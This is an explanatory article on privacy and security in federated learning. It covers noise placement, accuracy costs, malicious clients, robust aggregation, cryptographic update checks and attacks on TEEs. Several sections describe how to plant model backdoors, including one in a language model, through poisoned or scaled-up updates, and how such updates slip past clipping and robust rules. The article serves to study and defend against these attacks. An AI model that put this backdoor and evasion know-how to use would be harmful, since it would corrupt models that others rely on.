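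A phone maker needs client-level privacy because one phone holds thousands of sentences by the same person. Protecting each sentence separately would not hide a name or medical complaint that the person types every day.

Hospitals that train a model together need to protect each patient. Client-level privacy would hide a whole hospital's contribution, which is more than the patients need and too much for a small federation to provide. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) used five clients per round. The researchers judged that client-level privacy would give an unusably large epsilon however much noise they added, so they clipped each training record's gradient and added noise to it. Hospitals have to do this clipping themselves, since the server sees only their combined updates.

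Record-level privacy may still be too weak for a patient with many records. When $\delta$ is zero, the epsilon for a group of records is the epsilon for one record multiplied by the number of records. If epsilon is 0.5 per record, a patient with ten records, one for each hospital visit, has an epsilon of 5, which is a weaker guarantee. The hospitals should therefore treat all of a patient's records as one unit. This is harder if the patient attended two hospitals that cannot compare their patient lists.

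Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion weights, shows why the unit of privacy matters. Its epsilon of 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. A short document with seven copies could therefore have an epsilon of about 14 (7 × 2).

A hospital that wants to hide its participation needs client-level privacy, but twelve hospitals are too few to achieve this with a useful model.

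### Who adds the noise?

What follows depends on whom the clients trust. Suppose a phone maker needs noise with standard deviation $s$ on the sum of $n$ clipped updates. The variances of independent noise terms add, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms.

| Placement | Whom a client must trust | Each client adds | Server adds | Noise in the sum | If $n$ = 10,000 |
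|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server | Nothing | $s$ | $s$ | $s$ |
| Local | Nobody else | $s$ | Nothing | $s\sqrt{n}$ | $100s$ |
| Distributed | Enough other clients, and the secure aggregation protocol | $s/\sqrt{n}$ | Nothing | $s$ | $s$ |

Central noise protects clients from analysts, the public and one another, but not from the server.

With local noise, each client's update is protected before it leaves the phone, even if everyone else is dishonest. But the sum is 100 times as noisy as with central noise, and the phone maker would need 10,000 times as many clients to make the average as accurate.

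Distributed noise avoids most of this loss. Each of the 10,000 phones adds only $s/100$, too little to protect its update if someone sees it alone. Secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the sum, where the small noises amount to

$$\sqrt{n \cdot \left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^2} = s$$

Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out how clients can add the noise themselves. Secure aggregation uses whole numbers, so each client rounds its clipped update and adds whole-number noise before masking it. In their tests, models trained this way were almost as accurate as those trained with central noise, with 16 bits or fewer for each number in the update. They warn against the shortcut of having all clients generate the same noise from a shared secret, because any client could then remove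 it.

As in the hospital example, colluding clients can subtract their own noise. Suppose 20% of the 10,000 phones collude with the server. The noise of the other 8,000 amounts to

$$\sqrt{8{,}000} \cdot \frac{s}{100} \approx 0.89\,s$$

which is less than the phone maker needs. To restore the full protection, each phone has to add $s/\sqrt{8{,}000}$ instead of $s/\sqrt{10{,}000}$. This is more by a factor of

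$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.8}} \approx 1.12$$

so allowing for 2,000 disloyal phones costs about 12% more noise, whereas local noise would cost 100 times as much. The same allowance can cover phones that drop out or fail to add their noise, as long as the total stays within 20%.

The guarantee depends heavily on that limit. If the server invents 9,999 of the 10,000 clients, the only real client is protected by noise of just $s/100$. A phone maker that cannot rule out fake clients must choose between local noise and an independent check on who takes part.

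The twelve hospitals face a less stark choice, because if each adds enough noise to protect its own patients without help, the total noise is only $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times the minimum. Patients lose no privacy by relying on their hospital to add the noise, since it already has their records. Hospitals that trust neither the cloud company nor one another could therefore accept local noise if they have enough patients.

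In vertical federations, the clients hold different facts about the same people, so they have to match their records. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains that adding noise before this step would spoil the matching. A trusted participant can add the noise afterwards, or the clients can add it jointly using homomorphic encryption or secure multi-party computation.

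### How much accuracy does the noise cost?

Critics of differential privacy object that the noise can make a model useless. In medicine, the results vary widely. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) reports a severe loss with local noise in medical imaging. Accuracy was 78.6% with pooled data and no noise, but 55.2% with two clients and an epsilon of 100. Even at an epsilon of 2,000, where the formal guarantee is meaningless, accuracy was only 75.6%. The models in *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025) reached 81.7% at an epsilon of 1 and 85.7% at 16. The two papers' tasks and methods differ, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they show that epsilon alone does not determine the loss.

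Some designers respond by accepting a weak guarantee. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) states that an epsilon below 1 typically reduces cardiovascular risk predictions to guesswork, and uses about 13.4 instead. The paper justifies this choice by arguing that the main threat is a server that reconstructs exact inputs. Noise at this level may well prevent that. But an epsilon of 13.4 allows one person's data to make an outcome up to about 660,000 times as likely, so it provides almost no guarantee against membership inference by those who receive the model.

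Making the whole training process private severely limits language models. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that the best model size for a given amount of computing is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. More computing power sometimes brings almost no improvement unless the developers also have more data or accept a larger epsilon.

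*VaultGemma* illustrates how differential privacy can reduce memorisation but also make a model less accurate. VaultGemma's developers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorisation, although every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy showed some. But VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly in a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for a similar-sized Gemma model. On a set of easy science questions, the scores were 52% and 71%.

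Noise can also lead a model to invent facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained an older model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles on the same topics. For recent topics in AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with an epsilon of 16, and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8. The model scored 32.9% before this training, so the most private version apparently learned nothing useful from the articles.

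Differential privacy is supposed to prevent a model from learning facts that occur only once, but the model made false statements in place of those facts instead of omitting them. This would be dangerous in a hospital, where a rare side effect may appear in very few records. However, the noise added for privacy did not noticeably damage what the model had learned in earlier training.

The results are much better for keyboards. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, Daly and colleagues compared Gboard's existing English model with one from the newer system, which adds central noise inside protected hardware. People typed as fast and corrected as many words with the new model, although it used a third of the privacy budget (0.215 rather than 0.641, in a unit related to epsilon). By Kairouz and colleagues' conversion, with $\delta$ at one in ten billion, epsilon fell from about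 8.3 to 4.7.

Better scheduling made much of this possible. The older system had to take phones as they became available, so one phone could contribute up to eight times in 5,000 rounds. The newer one collects the encrypted data first and can spread it evenly, using each phone's data at most three times. For the same privacy budget, the older system would have needed 85% more noise.

Training first on public data also helps, because the model then has less to learn from the private data. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) applies this approach to Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard, and the resulting model predicted words slightly better than the one already in use. But the new model also had a more modern design, so the comparison does not show how much the noise reduced accuracy. The noise does not protect the public data, which matters if that data contains personal details that someone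 posted by mistake.

The phone maker has millions of clients and a small model, so it can give a fairly strong guarantee without losing too much accuracy. The hospitals have far fewer patients, and should choose a simple model if it predicts drug reactions well enough. NIST reports that logistic regression and decision trees often stay highly accurate with differential privacy, while large neural networks need more noise.

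## What follows if some clients are not trusted?

Secure aggregation and noise protect honest clients' data. They do much less to stop a client from sending a false update, because nobody else can see the data the update supposedly came from.

Clients have various reasons to cheat. In *SMTFL*, a scheme for federations without trusted participants, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out that hackers can take over badly secured devices and that a competitor may want the project to fail. If the organiser pays for contributions, a client with little data may invent an update, and another may save computing time by returning the server's own model with small changes. These two clients intend no harm but can still damage the model.

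### Damaging the model and planting a backdoor

Some poisoning makes the whole model worse. The attacker can train normally and then reverse the sign of the update, which pushes the model away from what the client's data supports. Suppose five banks train a fraud detector, and four honest banks send changes of +1, +2, +3 and +7 for one of its weights, an average of +3.25. If the fifth bank sends −20, the average of all five is −1.4, and the weight moves the wrong way. The banks would probably notice such an attack, because the model would stop improving.

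A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, planted several backdoors in test models. One model labelled red cars as cats, another completed "people in London are" with "aggressive", and a third rated any tweet containing "I feel great" as negative. In the banks' case, a dishonest employee could teach the fraud detector to approve every payment with a certain reference number. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this, since they are unlikely to include that number.

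An attacker can falsify the training data or the update itself. Falsifying the update is more powerful, because the attacker can enlarge it to outweigh everyone else's. Suppose the current model is $\theta$, the attacker wants to replace it with $\theta^*$, and the server takes a plain average over $K$ clients. The attacker sends

$$u = K(\theta^* - \theta)$$

The server divides this by $K$ and adds it to $\theta$, which gives $\theta^*$ plus the honest clients' share. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the new model is almost exactly the attacker's.

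*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on two image classifiers, with 30 or 40 clients per round. One client taking part in one round could install a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 for one classifier and 100 for the other.

### Limiting the size of updates

The simplest defence is clipping, which limits the length of each update and is also used in differential privacy. With a limit of 4, the banks' changes become +1, +2, +3, +4 and −4. Their average is +1.2, so the weight moves in the right direction again, though more slowly than the honest banks wanted.

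Clipping does not fail at one particular share of bad clients. Instead, the attackers' influence grows with their number. Lycklama and colleagues measured how often a backdoor for common inputs worked when clipping was in use:

| Task | Attack mostly fails | Attack works more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Up to 6.6% of each round's clients are bad | 26.7% are bad |
| Photographs of objects | Up to 5% are bad | 50% are bad |

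If the limit on update length is too loose, attackers can still outweigh the other clients, and if it is too tight, training slows down. Honest updates also shrink as the model improves, so a fixed limit becomes looser over time. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the limit at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates in the current round. Up to half of the clients could lie about the lengths of their updates without pushing the median outside the honest range.

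Clipping did not stop backdoors for rare inputs. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model classify European-style 7s as 1s, and in another, photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Even with clipping, one malicious client that took part in every round reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds for the digits and 500 for the planes. Hardly any honest clients have such images, so honest updates do little to correct the error. An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding a small pattern of pixels to it.

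These attackers only need to train on falsely labelled data and otherwise follow the protocol, so their updates can be normal in size. Clipping is still worth using in almost any federation because it prevents one client from taking over the model in a single round and reduces accuracy only slightly. It protects much less against a client that can take part in many rounds.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

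Other rules compare the updates with one another. The table applies them to the five banks, whose changes are +1, +2, +3, +7 and −20:

| Rule | Method | Result | Bad banks it can withstand out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Average all the changes | −1.4 | 0 |
| Median | Take the middle value, separately for each weight | +2 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and the lowest value, average the rest | +2 | 1 |
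| Krum | Pick the one update that is closest to its neighbours | +2 | 1 |

Krum needs an assumption about the number of bad clients. If there are $M$ clients and the designer allows for $A$ bad ones, the score of client $m$ is

$$s_m = \sum_{n \in N_m} \lVert g_n - g_m \rVert$$

Here $g_m$ is the client's update and $N_m$ is the set of the $M - A - 2$ updates nearest to it. The server uses the update with the lowest score. With $A = 1$, each bank's score is its distance to its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 3, 2, 3 and 9 for the honest banks and 43 for the bad one, so the server picks the second bank's update, +2.

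Colluding clients can beat Krum if there are enough of them. When $A$ bad clients send identical updates, each has $A - 1$ neighbours at a distance of zero. If that is at least $M - A - 2$, their score is zero and they win. Krum therefore needs at least

$$M > 2A + 1$$

so it can withstand only one bad bank out of five. The median can withstand any number below half.

Withstanding an attack here means only that the attacker cannot move the result arbitrarily far. The median stays between +2 and +3 whatever the fifth bank sends, but the bank can choose where in that range it falls.

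These rules work best when honest clients send similar updates, but honest updates often differ. The bank that sent +7 may serve a region where fraud takes a different form. Judged by the numbers alone, its honest update looks more suspicious than a false update of +1 would. The median and Krum both give +2 instead of +3.25, the average of the honest updates, so the model learns less about that region.

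Attackers can use the differences between honest updates to hide false ones. The Min-Max attack, for instance, keeps a false update no further from any honest one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In a model with millions of weights, this still leaves an attacker plenty of room to push the model in a harmful direction.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, measured what such rules cost when honest data differs. Ten clients held different mixes of images, and in some runs one of them reversed the sign of its updates. The table shows the final accuracy:

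| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, reversed sign | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 49.5% | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| Median | 63.3% | 62.3% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| Krum | 59.2% | 53.2% | 47.9% | 43.1% |

The median almost completely neutralised the attack, but it made results 12 to 19 percentage points worse when there was no attack. Krum did worse than the median in every case, and on clothing data it did worse than no defence. A federation with varied data should test a robust rule on honest clients before relying on it.

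### False updates that expose other clients' data

Yue and colleagues' main subject is a client that poisons the model in order to learn other clients' data. They call it "maliciously curious". The attack needs only one client and no access to anyone else's update:

1. As in the earlier attack on other clients' sentences, the client gets the combined update by comparing two successive models. Secure aggregation does not prevent this.
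2. It searches for images that would have produced such an update, and guesses which aggregation rule the server used.
3. It sends a false update of its own, such as one with the sign reversed, to slow down training.

The third step helps because updates to a poorly trained model usually reveal more about the data than updates to a well-trained one.

Some defences can make clients' data easier to reconstruct. A robust rule that discards some updates does this by leaving fewer clients in the average. Noise that clients add to their own updates hides the data but also slows training. In the first 20 rounds of the paper's experiments, more noise sometimes gave the attacker better reconstructed images. According to the paper, the wrong defence improved the quality of the reconstructions by 10–15%.

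The danger is real but the evidence for it is limited. Yue and colleagues used small grey images and ten clients. After ten rounds, a client that planted a backdoor had a reconstruction error just 1 to 11% lower than one that only watched, depending on the dataset and the model's starting weights. The results also varied considerably between runs, with reported accuracy ranging from 57.3% to 69.4% for the same backdoor attack on the undefended digit classifier. The mathematical argument gives only an upper limit on the reconstruction error, so it doesn't prove that the error falls when training slows.

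The attack is also easy to notice, because it works only while the model performs badly. Reversing the sign cut accuracy on digits from 81.4% to 48.1%. Hospitals that test each new model on their own patients' data would see the damage, though perhaps only after the attacker had collected what it wanted.

### How many bad clients are realistic?

When the clients are phones, attackers probably control only a small share of them. Lycklama and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to control 5% or more of a round's clients, because the server picks them at random from a huge pool. For Google's Japanese keyboard, 1% of the 35.5 million available phones would have been 355,000 devices, and breaking into that many is expensive. But if the server cannot tell real phones from fake ones, an attacker can run fake (Sybil) clients on rented computers, which may be far cheaper.

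*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that most research exaggerates the danger from malicious clients. Many studies assume that 20–50% of clients are malicious, that malicious clients take part in every round, or that they can see honest clients' updates before sending their own.

Chen and colleagues support the argument with two calculations, both for a federation of 100 clients from which the server picks ten per round. In the first, an attack needs at least four bad clients in a round. They calculate that the attacker must control 71 of the 100 clients to be 99% sure of getting them. This is slightly too high because it treats the ten picks as independent. The server picks ten different clients, so 69 are enough.

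The demand for 99% certainty is a more serious problem. An attacker with 20 bad clients gets four or more of them into about one round in nine, which gives the attacker more than 50 opportunities over 500 rounds.

The other calculation is more misleading. Chen and colleagues put the chance that an attack can last for five consecutive rounds at $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000, and call this almost impossible. But that is the chance for one particular client. An attacker with several clients needs only one of them in each round:

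| Bad clients out of 100 | Chance that at least one is in all of five given rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 61% |

The risk is higher than even the first row suggests, because the attacker can wait until it happens to be in several consecutive rounds. Over 2,000 rounds, the length of the paper's longest experiments, a single client has nearly a 2% chance of being in five consecutive rounds at some point.

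Chen and colleagues' experiments are more informative. They simulated 100 clients, with ten picked at random each round, on six datasets of images, text and tables. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and the server used FedAvg without any defence. The researchers tested up to six backdoor attacks per dataset and averaged their success over the last tenth of the training rounds, so that one lucky round would not count as success. They compared an "ideal" setting, where clients were alike, with a "practical" one, where clients' data, computing power and connections varied.

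In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended much more on the attack and the data. On hospital discharge records, one attack designed for rare inputs still worked consistently, while three others did much worse. On shopping records, an attack that split its trigger among several clients did well at one proportion of malicious clients, but the model's accuracy on normal inputs collapsed at the same proportion, which would have exposed the attack. On some image and text datasets, several attacks still worked well.

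The study therefore shows that backdoors are less reliable than many papers suggest, but not that federations can ignore them. It reports no results for attacks that degrade the whole model. The paper defines its two settings with different amounts of variation among clients, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of picking clients at random. The paper also excludes attackers who enlarge their updates, on the grounds that this visibly harms normal accuracy. But one client can take over the model in a single round by enlarging its update, and an attacker who does this in the last round may not care about being discovered.

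Chen and colleagues also compared 14 software platforms for federated learning. Eleven, including platforms from Google, Microsoft, Huawei and ByteDance, offer no defence against poisoning. The other three offer Krum, and two of these also offer a related rule called Bulyan. Some of the 14 are only research simulators, but six of the eight that organisations can use in real deployments also have no such defence. A team therefore can't assume that the platform it installs protects against bad clients.

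The argument for assuming a small share of bad clients does not apply to the five banks, because one bad bank is 20% of the federation. Every bank takes part in every round, so random selection offers no protection, and one dishonest employee with the right access may be enough to compromise a bank. Such an attacker could patiently plant a backdoor for rare inputs despite clipping. The banks could sue, but they would first have to find the backdoor and prove who planted it.

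### Checking updates that nobody may see

The server needs to know an update's length to clip it, and it has to compare the updates to use the median or Krum. Secure aggregation hides this information. If the five banks mask their updates, the server receives only the sum, −7, and can't tell whether one bank sent −20 or all five sent moderate values. Asking the banks to clip their own updates doesn't solve this, because a malicious bank would not comply.

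One compromise is to check clients in small groups. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, three clients combine their updates, and the server tests how the group's total affects the model's accuracy. The groups change from round to round, and a client that is often in harmful groups eventually has to leave. The scheme identified malicious clients with over 95% accuracy and wrongly flagged at most 5% of the honest ones. But in the tests, malicious clients attacked in every round, so one that attacks only occasionally might escape detection. The server also learns totals over just three clients, whereas the twelve hospitals require totals over at least six to allow for collusion.

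Cryptography offers better solutions. In RoFL, each client proves to the server that its hidden update is within the limit:

1. The client puts its masked update into a cryptographic commitment, which hides the values but prevents the client from changing them later.
2. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that every value, or the length of the whole update, is within the limit.
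3. The server rejects any client whose proof is invalid.
4. The server adds up the remaining commitments and recovers only the total. It also checks that the masks cancel out correctly, which the original masking protocol does not do.

For an update of 8,192 values, the client took 5.5 seconds to create the proof and the server took 0.57 seconds to check it, both on a fast cloud machine. The client sent about 1.6 megabytes, roughly 48 times the size of the values alone at 32 bits each. The time grows in proportion to model size, so a million values would take the client about 11 minutes.

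Lycklama and colleagues reduce this by having the server check only a random sample of the values, which it chooses after the client has committed to all of them. If 5% of the values are too large, a sample of 100 misses them all only about 0.6% of the time. Sampling works for a limit on each value but not for a limit on the total length, because a single enormous value could make the length calculation wrap around and give a small result.

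If the masks do not cancel out, RoFL's server abandons the round and tries again with other clients. This is a minor nuisance when the clients are millions of phones, but a group of five banks has no other clients to try, so one bank could stop the training.

Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, instead have the clients check one another's updates:

1. The server publishes the rule that every update must satisfy.
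2. Each client splits its update, and a proof that it satisfies the rule, into secret shares and sends an encrypted share of each to every other client.
3. The clients test their shares and publish short summaries.
4. The server combines the summaries. Because there are more of them than it needs, it can correct false ones from malicious clients.
5. The clients add up their shares of the valid updates, and the server recovers the total.

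EIFFeL can enforce any rule that applies to each update separately, and it can remove a bad update without abandoning the round. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for a small digit classifier, and the model became as accurate as one trained without an attack. However, every client must send a share of its whole update to every other client, so traffic grows quickly with the number of clients.

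The number of malicious clients $m$ among $n$ must satisfy

$$m < \left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{3} \right\rfloor$$

This allows 32 malicious clients out of 100 and two out of twelve hospitals, but none out of five banks. EIFFeL also assumes that no more than $m$ clients collude, because any $m + 1$ can combine their shares to reconstruct an update. If the hospitals allow for two malicious members, any three that collude can read everyone's updates. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (2024) describes a similar method, in which clients calculate the squared lengths of one another's hidden updates. Each additional malicious client raises the minimum group size by two.

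ELSA, a protocol from 2023, uses two servers. Each client splits its update into two parts that look random on their own and sends one to each server. For example, a bank could split +7 into 52 and 55, which add up to 7 modulo 100. The servers jointly check that the hidden update is within the limit, then add up their parts. According to the survey *Modular Federated Learning* (2025), ELSA remains efficient when bandwidth is tight, while RoFL and EIFFeL do not. This efficiency depends on the two servers not colluding.

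Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for a company such as Meta, because an independent organisation would have to do half of the computing for a model it has no interest in. This objection is fair for a single company's app but weaker for hospitals or banks, which might already have an association that could run the second server.

| | RoFL | EIFFeL | ELSA |
|---|---|---|---|
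| Who checks | The server | The other clients, with the server | Two servers |
| What they check | Size of the update | Any rule for a single update | Size of the update |
| Main cost | Slow proofs, large messages | Messages between all clients | A second server |
| Main added assumption | Genuine client keys, as in the masking protocol | At most $m$ clients collude | The servers do not collude |

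None of these systems can apply the median or Krum, which require comparing the clients' updates. *ScionFL* (2022), which presents a competing protocol, tested ELSA's size checks against the Min-Max attack with 10% of the clients corrupted and concluded that the checks were too weak. General secure multi-party computation could run any rule on hidden updates, but Lycklama and colleagues consider its overhead prohibitive at the scale of phones. Five banks with a small model might be able to run it.

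Otherwise, the banks have to decide which threat is worse. If they fear a backdoor more than a leak of customer data, they could let the server see individual updates and use the median, which can withstand two bad banks. If they fear a leak more, they could use secure aggregation with proofs of size, though a patient member might still plant a backdoor for rare inputs.

### Differential privacy against poisoning and inference

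Differential privacy might help with both problems, because a model that hardly depends on any one client is harder for that client to corrupt. But the formal guarantee is weak. With a client-level epsilon of 3, it still allows one client to make a backdoored model up to 20 times as likely, and it allows a larger increase when several attackers cooperate.

Naseri and colleagues tested how well it works in practice. In their main experiment, 2,400 clients trained a digit classifier, 24 of them per round, including one attacker:

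| Defence | Backdoor success | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping with a limit of 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Clipping with a limit of 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Clipping at 5 and a little noise | 16% | About 90% |
| Local noise, epsilon 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central noise, epsilon 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping alone. In this experiment, that conclusion depends on comparing central noise with the looser clipping limit. Clipping at 3 stopped the backdoor almost as well as central noise did, and kept normal accuracy 12 points higher. The evidence for noise is stronger on a word-prediction task with 51,548 Reddit users, where three backdoors worked about 80% of the time without a defence. Clipping reduced this to 60–70% and central noise to 39–50%, with accuracy falling from 19% to 16%. But the researchers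 tried only one clipping limit there, and a tighter one might have done better.

The table's result for local noise assumes that the attacker also clips its update and adds noise, which a malicious client has no reason to do. When only the honest clients added noise, the backdoor worked better than with no defence, because their updates were weaker and noisier than the attacker's. When 30 of 100 clients were attackers, normal accuracy on digits also fell from about 96% to 76%.

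Noise was clearly better than clipping at protecting privacy. In a separate test, four clients trained models together, and one of them tried to work out whether certain records belonged to the others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On hospital discharge records, the client was right 66% of the time without a defence, 65% with clipping, 58% with local noise and 52% with central noise. The noise reduced the model's accuracy from 56% to 48% or 45%. Epsilon was fairly high, at 8.6 for local noise and 5.8 for central noise.

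Neither kind of noise stopped attacks that infer a general property of a client's data. Ten clients trained a model to recognise gender from photographs, and the attacker tried to infer the race of the people in another client's pictures. Central noise with an epsilon of 8.1 only reduced the attack's score from 87% to 85%. With an epsilon of 4.7, the gender classifier was right 57% of the time, which made it almost useless. A bank that wants to hide facts about its customers as a group, such as how many are in debt, therefore can't rely on noise in such a small federation.

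Central noise worked best overall, but in these experiments the server had to see each update to clip it. With secure aggregation, clients have to clip their own updates and add their own noise, and a malicious client can skip both. A proof of size, as in RoFL, would catch an oversized update but not missing noise, so the honest clients would still need to add extra noise as a safety margin.

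## Which new parties must be trusted once a protection is added?

Several defences work only if a new party can be trusted. Secure aggregation needs a registry that lists only genuine clients, and ELSA needs two servers that don't share their data with each other. A TEE can force a server to add noise correctly, but the chip's maker and the program's developers must then be trusted too.

| New party | Protection that needs it | If it is dishonest or compromised | How anyone would notice |
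|---|---|---|---|
| Key authority | Secure aggregation, encrypted connections | The server can surround a real client with fake ones and work out its update | Members compare the certificates with the real membership |
| Two servers that must not collude | ELSA and similar protocols | Together they can read every update | Probably only through a leak or a whistleblower |
| Chip maker | TEEs | An attacker may read protected memory or forge proofs of which program is running | Researchers discover the flaw; a forged proof looks genuine |
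| Authors and reviewers of the program | Every tool, and TEEs in particular | An approved program leaks data | Someone reads the published code |

### Key authorities and separate servers

The twelve hospitals had their own association issue certificates so that the cloud company could not create fake hospitals. If a thief steals the association's signing key and gives it to the company, the company can create them. A hospital could detect this by asking for the certificates used in a round and calling the other members, but nobody could do this in a system with ten million phones.

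An authority that holds decryption keys, as in the framework HybridAlpha, has more power than one that only confirms identities. Avent and colleagues considered giving the key for homomorphic encryption to an outside party. They objected that most such schemes need new keys often, and that federations do not usually have a trustworthy outsider. If the outsider secretly gave the server the key, the server could read every update, and the messages between the parties would still look normal.

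Some zero-knowledge proofs also need an authority, though only once. The most compact kinds start from public numbers that someone computes from secrets. Those secrets must stay hidden, because anyone who knows them can forge proofs. If the bank that sent −20 knew them, it could "prove" that its update was within a limit of 4, and the server would accept it. Other kinds of proof avoid this risk but are longer or take more work to check.

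With two servers, the danger is that their operators share data. In the earlier example, a bank split +7 into 52 and 55 and sent one part to each server. If the operators share their parts, they can add them and read the update, and the protocol would not reveal that they had done so. The parts can also be exposed without the operators intending it. If both rent machines from the same cloud company, one administrator there may be able to see both parts. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* calls it unrealistic to assume that the servers will keep their data separate when a single company runs the federation, an objection Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also raised.

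### How a TEE proves which program it is running

A TEE lets a single company restrict itself without finding an independent partner. Suppose a client wants to send an update to a program on the company's server. Remote attestation typically works like this:

1. The operator loads the program into the TEE. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so the operating system and the administrator see only scrambled data.
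2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program at all.
3. The program creates a pair of keys. The hardware signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the public key, using a signing key that the chip maker has endorsed.
4. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
5. If they match, the client encrypts its update so that only this program can decrypt it.

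The client needs a source for the expected fingerprint. Developers can publish source code that always compiles to the same program, so anyone can compile it and compare fingerprints. Someone also has to read the code, because a program with a back door also receives a valid report.

Phones cannot check whether source code is safe, so some systems add a *transparency log*, a public record whose readers can detect any change to past entries. A phone sends data only if the program's fingerprint is in the log, and experts can inspect the log's entries. The log's operator then becomes another party to trust, since a dishonest operator could show an entry to the phones and hide it from the experts. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that catching such an operator requires other people, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare what they see. Running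 the log inside a TEE removes the need for these people, but the log then depends on the hardware too.

### What an attacker can do to a TEE

Some information leaks without anyone breaking the encryption. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, list three ways this can happen, called side channels: through the length of encrypted data, the time a program takes, and the pattern in which it uses memory. For example, if a phone encrypts everything its owner typed in a day, the length of the encrypted message shows roughly how much they typed. Programmers can prevent some leaks by making a program take the same steps whatever the data is, but they have to do this for each program.

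A TEE is also vulnerable when it restarts. It loses its memory when it shuts down, so it saves encrypted copies of its state on an ordinary disk. The operator cannot read or alter these copies, but can keep an old one and load it later, which is called a *rollback* attack. In a *forking* attack, the operator starts two TEEs from the same copy, and each behaves as if it were the only one.

The three hospitals from the earlier example show the danger. Their TEE reports an average stay of 5.2 days for ten patients. The operator goes back to the state before the calculation, withholds hospital A's message and runs it again. The TEE now reports 4.67 days for nine patients. The operator calculates

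$$10 \cdot 5.2 - 9 \cdot 4.67 \approx 10$$

and has the stay of A's only patient, although the TEE worked correctly both times.

Noise alone does not solve this. If the TEE adds fresh noise in every run, the operator can repeat the calculation and average the noise away. If it adds the same noise each time, the operator can cancel it by subtracting one result from the other. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Confidential Federated Computations* that a system has to prevent unauthorised repeat runs altogether.

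In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two practical attacks that require opening the server. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both use a device fitted between the memory modules and the machine. They exploit a weakness in current server TEEs, which always produce the same encrypted result for the same data at the same memory location.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their device for under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work for such equipment. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date. The key let them sign false reports that an unprotected program was running in a TEE. They also extracted secret keys from protected programs on AMD's newest server processors.

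Neither company has fixed this. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change how its current processors encrypt memory. AMD said in a security bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no fix because its technology was never meant to withstand physical attacks.

Guarded data centres make such attacks harder for outsiders, but they help much less if the clients distrust the data centre's owner. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. For the twelve hospitals, a TEE would be a good defence against a curious administrator who works remotely, but a weak one against a cloud company determined to open its own machines. The hospitals could accept only chips confirmed to be in a secure place, but they would then have to trust whoever confirms it.

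Physical security is not enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on one generation of AMD server processors. The attack extracted a secret that attestation depends on.

### Clients as auditors

A restarted TEE cannot tell by itself whether it has received the newest saved state. A TEE that never saves its state avoids the problem, but then a single crash can destroy weeks of training. Takagi and Hasegawa, who work at the Japanese internet company LY Corporation, propose in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that clients do the checking:

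1. At the end of each round, the TEE signs a record of what happened. The record contains a fingerprint of the previous one and names randomly chosen clients as auditors for the next round.
2. The server loads the saved state and the records into a TEE for the next round, and sends the TEE's report to the auditors.
3. Each auditor checks the report and signs it, unless that auditor has already signed a continuation of the same record.
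4. The TEE combines the clients' updates and adds noise only after enough auditors have signed.

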